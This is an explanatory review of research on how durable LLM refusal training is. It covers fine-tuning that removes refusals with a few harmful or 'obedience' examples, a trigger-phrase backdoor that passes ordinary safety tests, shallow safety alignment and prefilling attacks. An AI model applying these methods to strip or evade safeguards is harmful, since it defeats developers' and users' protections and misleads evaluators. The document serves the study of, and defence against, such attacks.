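Bai and colleagues were also mainly explaining why RLHF had not damaged their models' other abilities. They applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on code and found that the models became better at programming. This is evidence that alignment training preserves earlier skills, but it doesn't show whether alignment survives later training. They expected that RLHF could "be mixed with or precede training for other objectives", but said that they had not demonstrated this directly.

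Later research supports part of the belief about size. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models can lose up to 80% of the progress they made in pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text, while larger ones keep more. But *RL's Razor* (2025) found that when models were trained to imitate answers to science questions, high accuracy on that task came with substantial losses elsewhere at every size tested. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the evidence on size as mixed and notes that no theory explains the effect of size in the networks people use in practice.

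Even if large models do keep more from pretraining, this is little comfort to someone who hopes that refusals will last, because refusal training comes afterwards. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model tends to return to what it learned from the larger body of data. They treat a model as a compressed record of everything it was trained on. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that a small amount of new training disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

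$$\Delta D_i \propto \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}$$

Here |𝒟<sub>*i*</sub>| is the amount of data in set *i*, and Δ*D*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much the model's fit to that set worsens. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

Their experiments support the same conclusion. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than models with less of it. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from forgetting. That comparison covered only three sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, so it may not hold for the largest models.

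### Being able to refuse and refusing by default

Research on forgetting usually measures capability, or what a model can still do, but safety depends on what the model does when asked. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed that the two can differ greatly. They taught a small model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

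The model still contained the facts. After the researchers retrained it on half of the original questions, it correctly answered nearly all of the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusals. Fine-tuning on ten examples lowered the safety score of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals raised it back to about 99%. The model may have kept its ability to refuse throughout, or refusing may be so easy to learn that ten examples taught it again. Even if the model kept the ability, that didn't prevent its safety score from falling to 0%.

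Ordinary fine-tuning usually weakens refusals less than fine-tuning meant to remove them. For *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained seven newer models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical material and measured abilities and default behaviour separately. Some defaults changed drastically. After the legal training, Gemma models became 54.9% less willing to answer requests with missing details. Refusals of unsafe requests were steadier. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, they fell by 1.1% in Qwen models and 7.1% in Llama models, with no clear effect of model size. Expecting refusals to survive a company's routine customisation would have been mostly right for these models, but that is a much weaker expectation than expecting them to survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

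### Two explanations that predict the same score

The argument has a simpler flaw, which would remain even if large models never forgot anything. Suppose model A broadly avoids harm, while model B has learned only to open with a refusal when a request looks harmful. After a test, the odds between these explanations are

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

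The last fraction is the odds before the test. The one before it, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the result is under A than under B. If both would refuse 99% of such requests, then 990 refusals in 1,000 is equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so someone who thought A twice as likely as B before the test should still think so afterwards. Sending 100,000 more requests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the ratio would still be 1.

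The test is still very informative about other things. Compare a 99% refusal rate with a model C that would refuse only 90% of the time:

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{990} \times \left(\frac{0.01}{0.10}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{31}$$

The result favours A and B over C by the same ratio, about 10<sup>31</sup> to 1, so it doesn't distinguish A from B. High refusal rates may have been so persuasive partly because they were overwhelming evidence that training had changed the models, and it was easy to treat them as equally strong evidence about what the change was.

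To separate A from B, a tester could prefill a few words of agreement and check whether the model breaks off. Suppose A would break off 80% of the time and B only 5%. If the model does so in one trial out of ten, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95^{9}}{0.80 \times 0.20^{9}} \approx 77{,}000$$

in favour of B. Even someone who had started out believing in A by 100 to 1 should now favour B by about 770 to 1. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the ten trials as independent, which overstates the evidence if one weakness caused all nine failures. But ten well-chosen trials can still do what 100,000 more ordinary requests can't. Anthropic ran its own models in 2022 and could have done such a test.

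### Other reasons the stronger reading appealed

Several other pressures probably made it easier to read refusals as a sign of lasting harmlessness. Most of these pressures are documented, but their effect on what readers believed is conjecture.

One reason was the comparison with base models. Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF improved helpfulness and harmlessness "by a huge margin" compared with simply making models larger, and OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3. These comparisons are fair, but a reader who knew how readily a base model continues toxic text might well have mistaken a large improvement for a solution. The papers don't show how many readers did.

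Early testers focused on offensive language, as OpenAI's toxicity test and Facebook's definition of an unsafe reply show. In December 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which journalists coax a new chatbot into saying something racist and then write about it. A chat-only test suits that worry quite well, because the embarrassment comes from what the company's own product says. It suits dangerous help less well, since someone who wants a working plan doesn't care whether it comes from the official website or a retrained copy. Tests designed to catch offensive language plausibly gave false comfort about dangerous help, but this is an inference.

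The evidence for product pressure is weaker. In *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (January 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote that users had disliked how often ChatGPT repeated that it was an AI developed by OpenAI. He believed this had pushed OpenAI to release a version that was easier to manipulate than the previous one, but he gave no measurements. If he was right, OpenAI was adjusting refusals to suit ordinary users, who would rarely notice a weakness that took effort to find.

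Expert testing was expensive, and Anthropic's researchers doubted that their crowdworkers could judge specialised answers. When Bai and colleagues compared their assistant with professional writers, crowdworkers preferred the assistant's answers about 57% of the time, but many of the prompts struck the researchers as "softball questions". After tens or hundreds of hours with the models, the researchers thought they could come up with many questions on which people would do better. Segerie roughly estimated that the human feedback for ChatGPT had cost about a million dollars, and said it still left obvious failures. There is no direct evidence that laboratories tested as they did because of cost.

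The vocabulary may have mattered too. In ordinary English, "harmless" describes a disposition rather than a record of behaviour. A harmless snake is one that can't hurt people. In the April 2022 paper, however, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "harmless" as they saw fit, so a harmlessness score summarised which answers those workers preferred. "Aligned" can also mean either that a model has been through a certain kind of training or that its goals match people's. A reader could move from the technical meaning of either word to the ordinary one without noticing.

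At least one researcher has admitted to expecting more from RLHF than he later thought justified. Segerie wrote that RLHF confuses a lot of people, and that he had once thought it a fairly good solution to outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the right goal. That is a different claim from saying that refusals would withstand attack.

### Who doubted it at the time

The doubts were public within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, Alexander pointed out that users were already getting round its restrictions with strange writing styles and encoded text. "Scratch it the slightest bit and the alien comes out", he wrote. He accepted that penalising a model for one bigoted remark would also make it less likely to make others, but he thought such generalisation was limited. ChatGPT could also explain eloquently why an answer was wrong and then give it anyway, which counts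 against treating a model's statements about its values as evidence that it acts on them.

Alexander expected OpenAI to fix most of the embarrassing failures and perhaps reach the usual level of computer security, where only governments and a few obsessives can break in. But he worried about systems for which one failure would be disastrous, or which might behave well only while somebody was watching.

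Segerie came closest to predicting what happened. His list included "superficially aligned agents", whose bad behaviour remained underneath, and he suspected that fine-tuning had mostly refined a model's upper layers. He also wrote that anyone with the weights could fine-tune a model in another direction, apparently at very little cost. He wrote this nine months before Qi and colleagues published their experiments, but offered no experiment of his own. He was more optimistic about attacks through the chat window, which he tentatively expected to disappear with better engineering and more capable models.

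Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that research in early 2023 but not the strong reading of its results. He regarded RLHF as a basic first step and warned against vaguely associating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. He wasn't persuaded by the objection that it would create a "false sense of security" by covering up problems. People could still study models trained without it, he argued, and companies that ran into such problems would use RLHF or some cruder fix anyway. The work he hoped to see next included research on failures too rare to show up reliably in the training data.

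Some of the criticism in the replies was unsound. One commenter called RLHF a "surface-level instrument" with unpredictable side effects and cited evidence of models falling into repetitive answers. Another pointed out that the model in that evidence, text-davinci-002, had been trained on human-written examples, without RLHF.

Most of the discussion was about whether RLHF had sped up investment in AI, but it turned to testing after Microsoft's Bing chatbot began behaving erratically in February 2023. One commenter said that average results on "tame canned datasets" may have nothing to do with how a model performs against an adversary, and that everyone there already knew this. The person he was answering wished they did, but didn't think so.

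## What did fine-tuning do to refusals?

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning removed most refusals from two of the year's best-known safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened their refusals. Later results mostly show that deliberate retraining still removes refusals, but they differ on how much ordinary retraining weakens them.

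### Ten examples

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make a set of example answers more probable. If *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is everything the model reads before example *i*, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the answer it should learn, training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(a_i \mid u_i)$$

This sum has no term that preserves refusals. If the examples contain no refusals, the model will still refuse a request only if the changes that fit the examples happen not to affect that refusal.

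Qi and colleagues used three kinds of training data. The openly harmful examples paired requests from Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker attacks with answers that complied. The obedience examples contained nothing harmful and trained the model only to present itself as obedient and agree to ordinary tasks. The benign data consisted of everyday instructions and answers from public collections that developers use to make models more helpful, including Alpaca and Dolly.

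The researchers tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 types of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, meaning that the model fully carried out the request. Four of the researchers also scored 400 answers. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by a version of kappa for two raters, was 0.54 for the five-point scores and 0.79 when answers were classed only as harmful or harmless.

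| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Each prompt stayed the same before and after training, so the prompt alone can't explain the increases.

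Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 took only five updates to its parameters. Ten examples are too few to cover all 11 prohibited uses, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo then complied fully with about 293 of the 330 requests. The training therefore affected refusals in general, not just refusals of the requests in the examples.

OpenAI's automatic checks on training files did not stop any of these experiments. Retesting the finished model might not have revealed the problem either. Qi and colleagues trained another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply only when a request contained a trigger phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the trigger, so a customer who ran only the ordinary test could have judged the model safe.

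### When nobody was trying to remove refusals

Fine-tuning on benign datasets also weakened refusals. After a single pass through Alpaca, using Meta's recommended settings, Llama 2 fully complied with 53 of the 330 harmful requests, up from 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 18 to 105. When the training examples were openly harmful, the model may have had a real tendency to avoid harm until it was trained to do the opposite, but that can't explain the results for benign data.

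This matters most for the dispositional claim, which is supposed to cover untested circumstances, including ones as ordinary as routine customisation. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that turns a chat model into a tutor for high-school students and trusts the original developer's safety training. The company has no reason to look for lost refusals, because it did nothing it would expect to affect them.

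Still, after training on Alpaca, Llama 2 fully complied with only 16% of the harmful requests. In both models, benign training consistently left refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weaker than others. If all the refusals came from a single tendency to avoid harm, they would probably have weakened more evenly, though Qi and colleagues suggested the simpler explanation that the safety data or the original training text covered some subjects better than others.

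Estimates of the loss also vary between studies. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca raised the share of requests Llama 2 didn't refuse from zero to 5.2%. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, got 18.5% with the same model and dataset, and the same kind of phrase matching to detect refusals. The training settings probably account for much of this difference.

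### Did training damage the models?

A model that stops refusing is more useful to an attacker if it keeps most of its other abilities. Qi and colleagues tested those abilities with MT-Bench, which rates general answers from 1 to 10. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before fine-tuning and 7.46 after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, still well above the 6.86 of Llama 2's largest chat model. Fine-tuning on the obedience examples lowered the score to 6.62, and fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered it to 6.68.

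On seven legal tasks, the model trained on harmful examples got worse at the four with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers and better at the three with free-form answers. When asked for cases relevant to copyright law, it cited real ones, while the original model gave hypothetical ones. These tests are small, but they are consistent with the model having kept most of its skills.

Kim and colleagues found that random damage to a model can affect its refusals much as fine-tuning does. They added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's parameters, and its refusals disappeared while its general ability was still declining slowly. The loss of refusals after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the training specifically targeted them. Refusals may depend on more delicate parameter settings than most other skills do, in which case almost any large enough change could remove them first.

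Some apparent losses of safety after fine-tuning come from classifiers mislabelling harmless answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice science questions and found that some of them then answered harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic classifier labelled many of these letters unsafe. One Qwen model's measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after this training, but that figure is a poor measure of how much the model would have helped anyone making a harmful request.

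Qi and colleagues were less prone to this error because they used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, phrase matching found no refusal in about 45% of its answers, while GPT-4 judged 31.8% to be fully compliant.

### Forgetting, obedience or careless settings

Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for why fine-tuning on benign data made models less safe: the models might have forgotten their safety training, or training for helpfulness might have pushed them away from harmlessness. Their versions of Alpaca and Dolly left out safety-related questions, so the training data contained thousands of requests and practically no refusals, and a model could learn from it to answer every request. The obedience examples contained no harmful content for the model to imitate, which shows that training a model to comply can be enough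 to weaken its refusals.

But training on helpful answers doesn't always have this effect, so it isn't enough to explain the effect by itself. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ORCA, another set of instructions and answers. The model refused every AdvBench request after 15,000 examples, and all but about one in 520 after 50,000. It also scored higher on MT-Bench than the models trained on Dolly or Alpaca. ORCA was slightly more similar to a public safety dataset than the other two were, but Kim and colleagues thought the similarity was far too low to explain the result. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that the choice of benign examples matters.

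In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting by keeping the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replacing the answers with ones from the model they were about to train, a Llama model with one billion parameters. The model lost far less safety when trained on its own answers than on the original ones. On the Dolly questions, it became slightly safer after one pass through the data, then got slightly worse.

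There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model samples answers *y* from its own probabilities *p*<sub>θ</sub>, the average push that they give its parameters is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Individual samples still push the model in various directions, but at the start of training these pushes cancel out on average. The pushes from the datasets' original answers don't cancel out, because those answers differ from what the model would have written. The experiment therefore shows that the new content causes the loss of refusals, rather than training itself. It can't separate forgetting from a shift towards obedience, since training on the model's own answers would prevent both.

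"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. Zheng and colleagues found with Llama 2 that ten refusals can bring back nearly all the others. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* argues, based on how models respond to changes in their parameters, that fine-tuning moves safety behaviours to less influential parts of the model rather than erasing them. On either account, the model keeps something that could produce refusals but stops using it by default. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

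Kim and colleagues attributed most of the loss of refusals to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each update. Qi and colleagues had already found that a high learning rate and small batches made models lose more refusals when fine-tuned on benign data. When Kim and colleagues chose better settings, Llama 2 trained on Dolly failed to refuse 4.6% of AdvBench requests, down from 16.0%, and its MT-Bench score rose. For Llama 2 trained on the obedience examples, better settings cut the share from 45.8% to zero, but an attacker who holds the weights has no reason to choose those settings.

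This is the strongest evidence against the claim in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) that improving a model's abilities in this way "inevitably compromises safety". Research on forgetting in general also casts doubt on that claim. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model could learn new tasks with little or no loss of old skills under suitable settings, but that its size alone did not protect it.

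Better settings only partly solved the problem. On a set of disguised harmful requests, they lowered Llama 2's rate of harmful answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%, and the model also became less willing to answer harmless requests that looked suspicious. A small Phi model still failed to refuse 18.3% of the plain AdvBench requests. Even where careful settings work, they are weak evidence that high refusal rates reflected stable harmlessness, because customers choose a learning rate for accuracy or cost, and a lasting disposition shouldn't depend on that choice.

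### Newer and larger models

Deliberate retraining can still remove refusals. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the attack success rate on Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter chat model rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes through harmful data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a similar collapse in refusals in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) also removed refusals from commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the OpenAI models they tested for general knowledge retained it.

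The results for benign training are much less uniform. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly five times each, changing only the random seed. Every combination of model and dataset became substantially more harmful, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also finds increased harmfulness after benign training in models that take sound as input.

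Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same Canadian research group as Fraser, found smaller and more mixed effects when they trained models for specific tasks and chose the settings for accuracy. Before this training, Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter chat model gave harmful answers to 5.1% of their 1,840 test questions. For the most accurate version, the rate was 6.9% after training on school mathematics and 3.6% after training on science problems with worked reasoning. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after the mathematics training. These rates count harmful answers, not missed refusals, and the models often complied with answers that the classifier labelled safe. The direction of the change could also depend on the test. After the mathematics training, the Llama model looked safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

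Other recent results also suggest that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken refusals only modestly. Murphy and colleagues found limited harm from such data in two 8-billion-parameter models, and Thede and colleagues had earlier found small losses after legal and medical training. Studies disagree on whether longer training increases the harm. Qi and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fall from 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca to 23.0% after five, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw a similar recovery. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that harmfulness rose steadily with longer training on every kind of data it covers, including mathematics and code. The studies used different models, data and judges, any of which could explain the disagreement.

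GPT-4o mini became less harmful when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspected that OpenAI had added safeguards during or after training. If so, the result is good for customers, but it doesn't show that the model's own refusals would have survived fine-tuning without those safeguards.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a different way of training. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

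$$p^{*}(r \mid x) = \frac{e^{g(r)/\beta}\; p_{\text{start}}(r \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where *r* is a course that an answer to prompt *x* can take, *g*(*r*) is its chance of being correct, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind only reweights what the model already does. If safe courses are as likely to be correct as unsafe ones, both get the same average weight, and the share of safe answers doesn't change.

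The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for mathematics problems and harmful requests, so the result may not hold for real models. Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful requests, and report that reinforcement learning maintained or improved their safety. They compared these with two 32-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained by imitation on different data, so part of the advantage may come from the data rather than the reinforcement learning.

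## Why does refusal training change mainly the first few words of an answer?

If an answer begins as a refusal, a base model will usually complete the refusal. Safety training can therefore produce complete refusals by changing little more than how answers begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this problem *shallow safety alignment*, meaning that safety training has changed the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. A model with deep safety alignment could still recover after beginning a harmful answer.

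Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments. The new study used the same 330 harmful requests and the same scoring by GPT-4.

### Finishing a refusal takes no safety training

Refusals usually began with the same few words. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1% of its answers to the requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Google's Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

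Qi and colleagues tested how much these openings matter by supplying them to the two base models, which had no safety training, and letting the models continue. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

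Gemma's base model, given the longest of these openings, did at least as well as the chat model did without one (2.1%). The base model's parameters hadn't changed, but it had already learned from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help.

This shows that safety training could work by only teaching a model to open with a refusal. To find out whether real training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared the chat models with their base models one token at a time.

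### Where the chat and base models differ

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that RLHF uses to penalize drift from the starting model, but calculates it separately at each position in an answer. At position *t* it is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\ln \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the answer up to that point, and the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. If the two models give every token the same probability, *D*<sub>*t*</sub> is zero.

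Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer to the bank robber, "Sorry" and "First". The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. Then

$$D_1 = 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.10} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx 2.22$$

Now suppose both models have read the first 20 tokens of a robbery plan. The chat model breaks off with probability 0.05 and the base model with probability 0.02:

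$$D_{21} = 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.98} \approx 0.02$$

The chat model's behavior differs greatly from the base model's at the first token of an answer, but hardly at all by the twenty-first.

Qi and colleagues found this pattern in both Llama 2 and Gemma. They gave the chat models and their base versions harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, and measured how much the models diverged at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. If safety training had worked against harmful content wherever it appeared, the chat models should have differed from the base models throughout the answer.

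The divergence is limited evidence because it measures how much two models differ but doesn't show what the difference is about. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had also seen chat models converge with their base models over the course of an answer on topics unrelated to safety. Some of the decline in divergence probably occurs because a half-written answer leaves fewer plausible ways to continue.

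The later difference isn't always negligible. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) found that the divergence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first 20 tokens. But a remaining difference needn't make a model safer. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) points out that a model uses the same parameters at every position, so training that changes the first token will also disturb later ones, possibly without making a refusal more likely there. The better test is to write the start of an answer for the model, past the point where it would have refused, and see how it continues.

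### Starting past the refusal

The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two others:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Training can make harmful answers rare by reducing only the chance that the model starts one. Suppose a model starts to write a robbery plan once in 1,000 tries but always finishes a plan it has started. An ordinary test will find a failure rate of 0.1%. If somebody writes the opening for the model, the failure rate becomes 100%.

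When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model produced a fully harmful answer 42.1% of the time, up from almost never. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 56.1% with 20, then levelled off at 57.0% with 40. Even with 40 harmful tokens supplied, the chat model gave harmful answers less often than the base model did with none. The chat and base model rates come from different tests, but they suggest that safety training had some effect beyond the first few words.

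A later test with longer openings was less favourable. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, gave Llama 2's chat model further training on ordinary refusals. Attacks still succeeded 75.3% of the time when the first 25 tokens of the answer were supplied, and 84.3% of the time with 100. This training had evidently not taught the model to stop partway through an answer.

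Shallow alignment also helps to explain attacks by people who can't write any part of the model's answer. Programs that search for text to add to a harmful request often aim only to make the model likely to start by agreeing, and rely on it to continue from there. One such program succeeded on 36.5% of Qi and colleagues' requests. Another attack, which sampled answers under many different settings and kept the most harmful one, succeeded on 54.9%, since a single sampled opening that doesn't refuse can be enough to lead to a harmful answer.

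The idea that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer explains less about the encoded requests that Wei and colleagues used in 2023. The model apparently never began to refuse those requests, so the result would look the same whether its defence was shallow or deep.

### Why a few updates are enough

Retraining the model exposes the same weakness. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

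Fine-tuning most strongly affects predictions of tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it. If the chat model gives the first word of a robbery plan a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. If it gives a word in the middle of the plan a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.2. Qi and colleagues found that the first few tokens had by far the highest losses and the largest gradients, and that the model's predictions for those tokens had changed most after a few updates. New training therefore acts fastest on the part of the answer that safety training had changed most.

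Qi and colleagues suspected that something similar happens with harmless data. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in many specialised datasets begin directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large early updates, which may disturb the refusal openings by accident. The attack success rate changed little after the first ten updates, which fits this explanation. On a dataset of conversation summaries, it was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% after more than 600. On database queries, it was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

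Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, the final rate fell from 23.4% to 3.8% for the summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% for the database queries. The data was the same, so much of the damage must have come from the abrupt start. Kim and colleagues later found, similarly, that poorly chosen settings cause much of the loss of refusals. But the gentler start made no difference with the 100 harmful examples.

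### Why training stops at the opening

In the written examples that a model is trained to imitate, refusals come at the beginning, because people rarely write half of a robbery plan and then refuse to continue. The training data therefore contains almost no answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals.

The model may learn little even from the later words of an ordinary refusal. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to *autoregressive consistency*, the tendency of a language model to continue in the direction its text has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict much of the rest. Imitation training directly raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token that already has a high probability produces only a small change.

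Lyu and colleagues prove that learning concentrates on the early tokens if the base model becomes almost certain of each later one. But when they measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests with written answers, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then settled at around 0.5. They regard this as a soft version of their assumption. At *p* = 0.5, training still pushes on a token with half its maximum strength, and the bound in their proof no longer rules anything out. Autoregressive consistency probably tilts training towards the opening, but these measurements don't show that it stops the model from learning on later tokens.

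Reinforcement learning usually doesn't correct this, though in principle it could, because it scores answers the model writes itself. Qi and colleagues explain that a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for continuing one. If it starts a robbery plan once in 10,000 tries, training on 100,000 of its answers will include only about ten such starts.

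Young argues that the problem would remain even if harmful openings were common. Let *h*<sub>*t*</sub> be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first *t* tokens and averaged over the ways the model might continue. The effect of the parameters θ on average harm is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

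The covariance at position *t* is zero unless the choice of that token changes how harmful the answer is likely to be. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a refusal and do no harm, while the other half open with a robbery plan and always complete it. Before the first token, the expected harm is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the first token, it is either 0 or 1, and no later token changes it. Training on harm then affects only the first token. Young calls the point where an answer's harm is settled the *harm horizon* and proves that this kind of training gives no signal beyond it, regardless of the amount of data or the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

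How far into an answer training reaches depends on how early the harm is settled. A real preference model might score a vague plan as less harmful than a detailed one, in which case tokens throughout the plan would matter. That point also depends on the model's habits. If the model sometimes abandoned a plan halfway, training could reward this and make it more common. Young allows for such cases with a second result, in which the training signal at each position shrinks with that position's influence on harm instead of vanishing. In real models, the signal later in an answer is probably weak rather than zero.

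In a more general explanation, Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens receive stronger training because they affect every later prediction, while the signal from later tokens fades as it passes through a long context. This explanation must be incomplete, since base models learn from the same kind of word-by-word prediction and become very good at predicting the later parts of a text.

The experiment is more persuasive than the explanation that accompanies it. While a Llama 3.1 chat model was writing, the experiment lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more strongly than the chat model did. This cut the success rate of four-token prefilling attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%. The base model's preferences evidently still influenced the later parts of the chat model's answers and helped it continue harmful text.

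Lyu and colleagues doubt that the problem is fully described by how far into an answer refusal training reaches. They inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, and the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. The models had already been refusing for many tokens, so a longer refusal at the start would not have protected them. Their output seems to continue in whatever direction the most recent text has taken, and that direction is only easiest to set at the start of an answer.

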